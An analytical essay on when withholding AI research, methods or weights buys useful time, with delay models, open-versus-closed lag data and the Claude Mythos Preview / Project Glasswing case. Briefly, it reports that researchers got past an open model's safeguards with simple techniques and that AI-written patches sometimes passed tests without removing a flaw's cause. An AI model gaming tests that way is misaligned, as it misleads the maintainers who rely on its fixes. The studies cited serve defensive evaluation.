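# Withholding AI research to gain time: how to estimate what a delay is worth

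## Why delay can be worth it when rivals will catch up

Publication restraint is a finder's choice to withhold all or part of something it could release. In AI research the finder is usually a company laboratory or a university group. It may withhold a result (the finding that something is possible), a method (how to do it, including the code), a model's weights (the trained parameters, with which anyone can run and alter the model) or access (permission to use a model that stays on its developer's computers). The difference matters most if the finder later changes its mind. A developer can quickly cut off access, but it cannot take back weights, or a published result or method. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that once a developer releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download,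 it permanently loses the power to control who uses the model or to withdraw it.

Computer security has long practiced this kind of restraint through coordinated disclosure, also known as responsible disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker first and the public later, usually by an agreed date, so that engineers can fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. *Computer science's public safety question* (Axios, 2018) reported early proposals to do the same in AI by holding a harmful paper until a countermeasure is ready, or by publishing the results but withholding the code and training data. A related practice for models is staged release, in which the developer releases a model or result in steps and checks for harm between them, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Some developers stop at an early step, at least for a while. OpenAI currently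 offers GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds and patches software flaws, only to vetted defenders, according to *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026).

The common objection to withholding research is that it is pointless, because somebody else will find the same thing. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that stopping the spread of capabilities "just clearly won't work" and that restriction is "a losing battle". Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, and a real halt would take more cooperation between the United States and China than the two countries have managed on other matters.

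The objection that rivals will catch up is strong against permanent denial, the aim of keeping a capability from others for good, but much weaker against delay, because a finder who wants six months only needs its rivals to be late. Suppose a rival could get a new method working two months after reading the paper, but would need eight months to work it out alone. If the finder stays silent, its lead time over that rival is eight months. Two of those months would have existed anyway, so the added delay is six. This calculation already assumes that the rival eventually succeeds. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security gave Axios a rule of thumb that picks out these cases, which is to consider suppressing a harmful finding if it was hard to discover but is easy to reproduce.

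### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case for delay has four premises:

1. Withholding adds delay: the people who would do harm get the result later than they otherwise would.
2. Somebody can do something useful in that time.
3. They will in fact do it.
4. What they achieve is worth more than the waiting costs.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) relies on all four when it says "We are in a defender's window" before advanced offensive cyber capabilities become widely available. Any one of them can be false while the other three are true.

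How much delay withholding adds depends on who is being delayed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer that restricts a dual-use model while outsiders look for substitutes. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group can steal weights, buy access through a middleman or turn to a foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software mostly cannot. In the baseline, which uses illustrative rates not estimated from data, sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43, so restriction leaves the attackers equipped about four and a half months before the defenders. Commey does not conclude that release is better. Casual attackers have hardly any substitutes, so a public release gives them almost the whole capability at once. A developer that justifies withholding as a way to delay attackers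 should therefore be able to specify which attackers it means.

The second premise fails where no defence can be built. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) argues that restricting a capability is better warranted when later safeguards are weak, and gives nuclear weapons as the example. This is a sound argument for permanent denial, but it gives less support to delay. If nothing can stop an attack, withholding the research for six months only postpones the attack by six months. Postponement has some value, but much less than protection. A short delay can therefore accomplish least against the harms that people most want to prevent.

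Even where a defence is possible, nobody may build it, or the chance to build it may go to the wrong people. Commey argues that a head start is useful only if the chosen defenders have protection running before attackers find a substitute or the model is released publicly, whichever comes first. O'Shei raises a related concern about who can use GPT-6 Cyber. Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are using it on their own defences, but independent maintainers, whose code large companies depend on, have no access and no corporate security budget.

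The last premise, that the benefits of delay outweigh its drawbacks, can fail because the harm was never that large. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits such a claim about Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that drew alarmed warnings in April 2026. Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the model's weights had leaked then. The evidence was that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Lambert judged to have reached the same threshold, had been public for over a month with little visible change. After a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert now largely stands by the claim but is "nervous about it". The inference was shaky even before October, because defenders had months to prepare between April and the release of GLM-5.3. A quiet month after that release is what one would expect if the delay had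 worked, so it is weak evidence about what an April leak would have done.

### The adaptation buffer

The best-known case for delay comes from the policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner mostly accepts that AI may soon make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that enough people would try, and that present defences would not reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that only a hard nonproliferation regime will do. Her main example of this approach is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, which proposes to keep catastrophic capabilities from rogue actors by tracking AI chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner objects to using these tools to deny access indefinitely, not to the tools themselves, and her objection rests on how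 costs change over time.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, supply the mechanism. Money buys computation at a rate set by hardware prices, and computation buys performance at a rate set by algorithms. If *i* is the sum invested, *f_h* the conversion from dollars to operations and *f_a* the conversion from operations to performance, then performance is

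*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*)).

Both conversions improve every year. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation available per dollar doubled about every two years, and between 2012 and 2022, the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, those rates halve the cost of a fixed level of performance roughly every six and a half months, or about 160-fold in four years. The observed fall was similar, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 for training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test. Chip performance per dollar has continued to improve, growing 49% a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

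Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this improvement. Over time, a given level of performance takes less money to reach (the access effect), and a given sum buys more performance (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore stay ahead even as everyone else reaches their former level. Staying at the frontier also keeps getting more expensive, with training costs there rising 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's figures.

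Toner therefore distinguishes two kinds of policy target. Somebody who wants to know how close AI is to general human ability, or to limit how many players can race for it, has a frontier target and can watch the handful of organisations with enormous computing clusters. Somebody who worries that a novice could hack the power grid has a fixed-capability target. The ability needed for that attack stays the same, but the cost of obtaining it falls quickly. She compares this to nuclear weapons that needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with a large garden. Controls on a fixed capability therefore become more invasive and less effective. Toner wrote that a task which needs a world-class cluster today can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives a shorter lag, a year or less, for the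 best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card.

Toner calls the interval in between the adaptation buffer. During it, the frontier developers have shown what the capability is, most attackers do not have it yet, and society knows roughly what is coming. She names two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first, and the only one that involves withholding anything, is to push back the date of wide availability through limited, targeted restraint, such as keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. The second is to start it sooner by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and more clearly, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people make a bioweapon.

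The value of the buffer depends on how long it lasts compared with how long the work takes, and the evidence since 2025 is not encouraging. AISI found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) found a similar gap. Six months is enough time to patch a lot of software, but far too little to retrain the operators of a country's power stations or build spare vaccine capacity, both of which Toner lists as uses for the time. For slow work like this, earlier forecasting would probably help more than longer secrecy.

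Toner acknowledges that the strategy has limits. She is pessimistic if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. A new technique could also make models already in circulation far better at hacking overnight, leaving no buffer. She does not offer the strategy as an answer to AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than they are.

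### Putting the time to use

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes capability-modifying interventions, which change what AI systems exist and who can get them, from adaptation, which reduces the harm a capability does, taking its spread as given. Withholding research is a capability-modifying intervention, but in the case for delay its only purpose is to give society time to adapt.

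Adaptation can act at three points. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less worthwhile, defence keeps an attempted use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. For terrorist attacks on infrastructure, avoidance could include international agreements to track and prosecute attackers, defence could include AI that finds and patches flaws, and remedy could include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. Remedies deserve more attention than they get in arguments about secrecy, because a hospital generator works regardless of which flaw the attacker used or who discovered it.

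To do any of this, a society has to assess the risk, choose a response, carry it out, measure whether it worked, and repeat the process. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release to give it time to do so, but they also give reasons to doubt that it will. The people who must act may not know of the danger, institutions may lack the money or skill, and governments may fail to coordinate. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. If the finder hides even the fact that the capability exists, nobody outside has a reason to start preparing, and the added delay is wasted.

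### Whom publication helps

Whether to withhold a piece of research depends on what publishing it would do. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a framework for judging this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another, and whether they could use it if they read it. Publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but not discover it, a group the paper places in a "Goldilocks zone". Who is in the zone depends on what the finder releases. A deep insight helps strong research groups that had just missed it, code helps weaker groups, and weights help those who could not pay for the training. A laboratory that publishes its paper and keeps the weights therefore delays poorly funded attackers considerably but a hostile state only a little.

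The same two questions apply to defenders, and Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. They leave out the general benefits of open science, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so their framework provides only one input to the decision.

Disclosure works well for software because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches most users through automatic updates. Flaws are also plentiful, so attackers may well find them unaided. Publishing after a short warning makes sense under those conditions, and AI researchers borrowed both the practice and its slogans. Shevlane and Dafoe think it transfers badly to AI, because AI misuse so often exploits ordinary social life. In one case they cite, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate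 a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which no software update can change. Detection also has limits. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news for research, found that articles which got past a detector were harder to catch afterwards. A detector for fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does net harm to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

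Their examples were text and speech. Much of the current argument is about models that find flaws in software, where the old comparison fits better than it did in 2020 because patches exist and spread. But the timetable no longer fits, because an embargo of about a month suits one flaw and one vendor, while a model that finds flaws by the hundred creates work for thousands of maintainers at once. Lambert describes emergency responders as already under strain.

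Unlike most people who argue about delay, Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set aside the thought that another group will soon publish the same research, and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The question is hard to improve on as a way to set a norm for a profession, because if every laboratory publishes in the expectation that the others will, they all publish. But a single laboratory can't use it to estimate how much time it will gain by withholding its work, since rivals who don't follow the norm will publish when they please. If a laboratory plans on a six-month delay and a competitor is going to post the same method in three months, the laboratory gains three months at most.

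## Estimating how many months withholding will buy

A laboratory cannot know when a competitor will post the same method, but it can make a disciplined guess. The number it needs is the added delay: the expected date on which others get the result if the finder withholds it, minus the expected date if the finder publishes it. For any one rival or attacker,

*D* = E[*T_w*] − E[*T_p*].

*T_w* is the wait if the finder stays silent, in months from the day it could have published. *T_p* is the wait if it publishes, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. *T_p* is close to zero for a model's weights, because anyone can download them in an afternoon. *T_p* is longer for a method, because a rival that has read the paper must still write the code, get the chips and train a model.

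People who argue about secrecy often use a different number, the observed gap between the best closed models and the best open ones. That gap measures how long rivals took to catch up when the leading laboratories hid their weights, published some methods, hinted at others and sold access to their models. We can't tell from it how long the same rivals would have taken if the leaders had published everything, or nothing.

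The gap's accuracy as an estimate of the delay depends on what the finder withholds. For weights, it is a fair approximation, because rivals could otherwise have downloaded them on the first day. For a method, it is too high, because it includes months of training that a rival would have needed even with the paper. For a model that its developer keeps entirely to itself, it may be too low, because rivals learn a good deal from using a product and could not use this one.

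### A first estimate from the number of rivals

The simplest way to estimate *T_w* is to count who else might find the result. Suppose *n* rivals work on the problem independently and each has the same constant chance of success, *λ* per month. The probability that a given rival still lacks the result after *t* months is e^(−*λt*), and the probability that all *n* still lack it is e^(−*nλt*). Integrating that over all future time gives the average wait for the first rival:

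E[*T_w*] = 1/(*nλ*).

If four rivals would each take 24 months on average, *λ* is 1/24 and the first of them succeeds after 6 months on average. A finder can correctly judge that each rival is two years away and still lose its lead in half a year.

The rediscovery rate, *r*, equals *nλ* if rivals get the result only by their own work. Theft and leaks increase *r*. For example, a 2% chance each month that the result leaks raises *r* from 0.167 to 0.187 and shortens the average wait to 5.4 months.

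The average also somewhat overstates the typical delay, because a few very long waits pull it up. With no leaks and four rivals who would each take 24 months on average, there is a 15% chance that at least one has the result within the first month. The median wait is just over four months, and the secret lasts more than a year about 14% of the time.

Which rivals count toward *n* depends on what the finder is worried about. A finder worried about criminals should count only the rivals from which criminals would get the result, which excludes any that would also withhold it. If two of the four rivals would withhold it, *n* falls to two and the average wait doubles to a year. A finder worried about a race between companies has to count all four.

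### When one discovery predicts the next

The weak point in this calculation is that it assumes each group's success is independent of the others'. A group usually succeeds for a reason, and the same reason may apply to its rivals.

In July 2026 Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai posted a proof about unclonable encryption, a branch of cryptography that works because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, posted a proof of the same result three hours and eighteen minutes later. The two teams worked separately, but UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* explains that they had started from the same talk and used the same AI model. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released, and according to Scientific American both papers credited it with the core ideas. Anyone who had estimated *λ* from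 the field's earlier record would have set it far too low, because the new model raised it for everybody at once.

A finder can account for this by considering two cases. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the discovery came from something everyone has, such as a new public model, in which case the average wait is one month. Otherwise it came from something specific to the finder, and the average wait is twelve months. The overall average is 6.5 months, much as before, but the risk is now highest at the start. If three months pass and nobody else has the result, the chance that the discovery came from a shared source falls from 50% to 6%, and the expected remaining wait is more than eleven months.

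But *r* rises with time if rivals' tools improve while the finder waits. If the rate in the four-rival example doubles after three months, the average wait drops from 6 months to 4.2.

Rivals also speed up when they learn that an answer exists. After OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946, Anthropic staff gave the problem to their own model, Claude Mythos. The Decoder reported that Mythos also solved it, often by a different route from OpenAI's. So before the announcement, Anthropic may well have had a model that could solve the problem but not have tried it.

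Even a rumour can prompt a rival to start work. OpenAI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came out in September 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company began the effort after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematical problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). "We were curious if ours could do it too," Altman wrote. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and they hastily published their own results, according to Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Altman thought the approaches looked different. OpenAI considered it unlikely that data from the other team's use of its products had helped its models, but could not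 rule it out.

A finder that withholds a method but lets others know it works should therefore use a higher *λ* than one that says nothing. How much higher is hard to say, but the Navier–Stokes case suggests that knowing a method works could eliminate most of the wait for a company with a lot of curiosity and computing power.

Two more near-ties in autumn 2026 involved the same two companies. One was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponentially long to solve. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on 26 October, and Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, dates the core discovery to 16 October. A company that decided that day to keep the algorithm secret would have gained at most ten days. Publication then helped other researchers, and a month later Cook (2026),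 in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, noted a simpler refutation.

The other was the proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs establish that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined on an *n* × *n* table of numbers, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially in *n*. Anthropic released its proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later that day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques looked similar, with a compression step followed by a classic argument called diagonalisation. But Anthropic proved that the circuit needs at least exp(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))) steps, while OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound of exp(Ω((log *n*)^(5/4))). That looks much more like two strong systems following the same promising route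 than like one copying the other.

These cases are good evidence that one leading laboratory's lead over another can be very short, but weaker evidence about the typical lead. Publication dates can be closer together than the discoveries were, since a company with an unpublished proof has every reason to release it within hours of a rival publishing first. Coincidences also make news, while nobody reports on the timing of a result that only one company found. Finally, these were all well-known problems, and a new training trick may answer a question that nobody else is asking, in which case the finder's lead could be much longer.

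### What older studies of software flaws found

Two 2017 studies tried to measure *r* for software flaws directly, before AI systems could find such flaws in bulk. The studies are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how much the estimate depends on which discoveries one counts.

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation obtained a private group's records of more than 200 secret software flaws and the code to exploit them. They estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. For *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Firefox and Chrome browsers and the Android phone system. They estimated that a second party found 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

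Those figures are equivalent to constant monthly rates of about 0.5% for RAND and between 1.4% and 1.9% for Herr and colleagues. Some of the difference probably comes from the samples. Professionals had kept the RAND flaws because they worked and had stayed hidden, whereas the software's makers had learned of all the others. Both methods also miss rediscoveries, because an intelligence agency that finds a flaw in somebody else's stockpile does not announce it, and nobody can report a flaw again once the maker has fixed it.

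Even the higher figure is about a ninth of the 17% a month in the four-rival example. In 2017 a government agency could reasonably argue from such numbers that most of its secret flaws would stay secret for years. That argument is hard to defend now that attackers and defenders can run similar models over the same code. A finder who used the 2017 rates today would probably greatly overestimate the delay, though no recent study has measured the current rates as carefully.

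### How far open models trail closed ones

The evidence is better for weights and access, because several groups track how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from the day an open model's weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. The scores come from a general index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Barry uses a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. AISI ran the models itself, on 70 short hacking tasks and on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into step by step.

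| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), general ability | Weights released 4 November 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo (US), general ability | Weights released 1 December 2026 | 175 days at release, 177 by 3 December |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, general ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
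| Barry | GLM-5.3 (China), cyber ability | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (China), short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (China), cyber ranges | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from measuring the gap at different dates. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, even if the existing one, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, has not become any worse. The Epoch figure for cyber counts back from October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published an assessment of GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by 17 September, so counting back from its release instead would shorten the gap by at least a month. Mantell and Stewart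 also warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

The choice of test matters as much. AISI found the same model four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model failed because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan. An attacker who needs a model to run a whole operation alone may still have to wait the longer time.

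The estimate also depends on what counts as catching up. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, reports that open models able to build complete exploits on their own arrived about five months after the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. In October, GLM-5.3 still trailed Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, 160 to 165. Both can be true because a model can pass the threshold that matters to an attacker before it catches up overall. For a fixed-capability target, the relevant measure is when models pass that threshold.

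The cyber gap has probably narrowed since 2025, but the general gap may not have. AISI's range of four to seven months is down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI development, but there have been only three eras, which is weak evidence of a trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the average general gap rose slightly, from three months to four. Raschka's lags show no steady direction: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

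Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with an advance, and the others then work out what it did and copy it. If they are right, someone who finds a truly new method should expect a longer lead than the current average, and someone who finds a small improvement should expect a shorter one.

None of these measurements includes the time a model spends inside a laboratory before release. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company has a capability for two months before it releases a model, and an open equivalent follows four months after the release, the company's lead over users of open models is six months. Adding the time before release to the lead over a rival laboratory would be a mistake, though, because the rival may have had an unreleased model of its own.

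### What shortens and lengthens the wait

Theft can end the delay without the finder knowing. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and software. According to the indictment, he had been copying files for about a year. A finder whose withheld research was copied this way would have kept counting months of delay after the delay had ended.

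Staff also take methods with them when they change jobs, often legally. TechCrunch reported in June 2025 that Meta had hired Trapit Bansal, a major contributor to OpenAI's first reasoning model. A departing researcher cannot lawfully take code or weights, but will remember which ideas worked and, perhaps more usefully, which ones failed. If a method can be explained in a few sentences, the number of people who know it is probably a better guide to the leak rate than how good the lab's security is.

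A third route is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. This requires access to the stronger model but not to its weights. A company can close this route by giving nobody access, but withholding the weights while selling access leaves it partly open.

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and tried to limit what rivals could learn from its outputs. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. OpenAI withheld the details of the method and the model's raw reasoning, showing users only a summary of the reasoning. It gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Rivals could still train on o1's answers, but not on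 its raw reasoning.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made a preview of its own reasoning model available in November. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's preview, it released DeepSeek-R1 with its weights and a paper explaining the method. DeepSeek already had the learning algorithm it used for R1 from its earlier work on mathematics, *DeepSeekMath*, which it had published seven months before o1 appeared.

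OpenAI's silence about the method therefore delayed DeepSeek by less than 130 days, since DeepSeek would have needed some time to train R1 even with full instructions. Later reproductions hint at how much time. Within days of DeepSeek's paper, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model playing a number game, though other developers took longer to train a model as strong as R1. A fair guess is that secrecy about the method delayed DeepSeek by one to three months. Keeping o1 itself private would have delayed DeepSeek longer, but then OpenAI could not have sold the model.

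A chip shortage increases the added delay, but only by slowing a rival's search for the method. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. A shortage also slows the training that has to follow the search, but the rival would face that wait even if the finder published. If training takes three extra months in either case, those months lengthen the lead time but not the added delay.

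A rival's own restraint can also lengthen the wait. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, temporarily held back the model's weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly done so, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The weights still came out, and Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. A finder can reasonably add a few weeks to its estimate for a rival's caution, but it should not assume that this caution will last as long as its own.

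### Getting to a range

Suppose a laboratory has found a training method that makes models much better at breaking into networks, and is considering whether to withhold it because it worries about criminals who rely on open-weight models. The laboratory could estimate the added delay as follows, using illustrative rates.

1. **Write down what it is withholding and from whom.** Here it is a method, and the people to delay are criminals who will wait for somebody else to train and release a model.
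2. **Estimate the wait if it publishes.** Suppose an open-weight developer would need three months to apply the paper and train a model.
3. **Estimate the rediscovery rate if it stays silent.** Count the developers that would release such a model, guess how long each would take to find the method, and add a monthly chance of theft or leaks.
4. **Repeat with a pessimistic and an optimistic set of guesses.** The pessimistic set should assume that rivals have the same tools and know that an answer exists.
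5. **Compare the result with past cases.** For weights, recent open models have trailed by about two to seven months. For a method, o1 is a useful check. An estimate far above these needs a specific reason, such as a question that nobody else is working on.

| Case | Developers that would release | Average time for each | Monthly chance of a leak | Average wait for the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
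| Pessimistic | 4 | 8 months | 5% | 1.8 months |
| Middle | 4 | 24 months | 2% | 5.4 months |
| Optimistic | 2 | 24 months | 1% | 10.7 months |

The last column gives the added delay if the developer that gets the method must then spend three months training a model, since it would have spent the same three months after reading the paper. But a developer that finds the method while training a full model has already done that work, which takes up to three months off each figure and leaves no delay in the pessimistic case. The added delay is therefore somewhere between zero and eleven months, most plausibly two to five.

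Luck widens the range further. Even if the middle row is exactly right, there is a 10% chance that somebody else has the method within 17 days and a 10% chance that nobody else has it after a year. A laboratory that wants to be 80% sure of finishing its defensive work before anyone else has the method needs to choose work that takes no more than about five weeks.

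## Finding out what defenders can do in those months

Five weeks is long enough to repair some serious software flaws. According to Anthropic's May progress update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), high- and critical-severity flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. But a hospital that has to replace an old network will hardly have started in five weeks.

Even when a defence is possible and the people who would build it know about the problem, they have to finish it before attackers get the result. In 2026, most of the difficulty was in finishing on time.

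### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Finding a software flaw is the first of several steps. Someone then has to triage it, which means reproducing it, checking that it is real and new, and judging how serious it is. The maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software, then receives a report, writes a fix, tests that it breaks nothing else and releases it. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the new version. Until an organisation does, attackers can still use the flaw against it, and the release may even help them, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was.

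Nobody can safely skip the testing. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, recall the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disrupted airports worldwide in 2024. System administrators also have to run their own tests and find a time when their users can do without the system.

The slowest step sets the pace. Suppose step *i* can handle *c_i* flaws a month, and a flaw that never waits in a queue takes *L* months to pass through every step. After *T* months, the number of installed fixes is at most

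*N* = (*T* − *L*) × min(*c_i*),

where min(*c_i*) is the capacity of the slowest step. Say a model finds 2,000 flaws a month, reviewers can check 600, maintainers can fix 100, and users install fixes as fast as they come out. If *L* is six weeks, a five-month delay yields at most 350 installed fixes. Doubling what the model finds adds nothing to that total, while doubling what the maintainers can fix raises it to 700. The order of work matters too, because fixing the 350 worst flaws does far more good than fixing 350 at random.

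AI has sped up finding vulnerabilities much more than fixing them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex, high-impact flaws under a range of conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and made no mistaken change to the program's behavior. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed some routes and left others open, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six hard cases are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since. But patching will still take up maintainers' time as long as they have to check AI-written patches carefully.

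### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is the best recent test of whether defenders can use a delay, because Anthropic withheld the model to give them time. The company's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage internal systems. In testing, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. In the model's system card, a published account of its testing, Anthropic says it limited the release because of this ability.

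On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to the model. They included launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The programme therefore promised up to 25 times as much for running the model as for direct support to the people who would have to deal with its findings.

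Anthropic withheld the weights and general access to the model, but it did reveal that such a model was possible. It published test results, described a few flaws that maintainers had already patched, and posted cryptographic hashes for many others. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Publishing the hash lets someone prove later what the text said without revealing it now.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days after the announcement |
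|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic staff start using an early version | 42 days before |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations have access | 0 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with hacking tasks blocked | 63 |
| By 17 September | GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar cyber ability, is public | 163 at most |
| 6 October | Anthropic expands its access programme for security professionals to three tiers | 182 |

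Anthropic widened access in early June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Days later it released Fable 5. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) described Fable 5 as the first model of its class for general use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two forms of the same new model. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 had safeguards against work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to trusted partners.

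The length of the delay therefore depends on whose wait is counted. The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class with its hacking ability blocked, while criminals waited about five months for an open-weight model that could build complete exploits (working methods of attack). If the alternative was to release Mythos Preview in April without effective safeguards, nearly all of those five months were added delay. Anthropic wrote in May that no company yet had strong enough safeguards.

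Some defenders got more of the five months than others. The first partners had the model for nearly all of that time, and some had been using it for weeks before the announcement. A security team outside the programme could use weaker public models and install whatever fixes the partners released. By the time Anthropic opened its expanded programme in October, anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for at least 19 days.

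### How capable the model was

The delay was worth having only if Mythos Preview could do something public models could not. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw from developing an exploit for it.

The advance in exploit development was large. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were looking at tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

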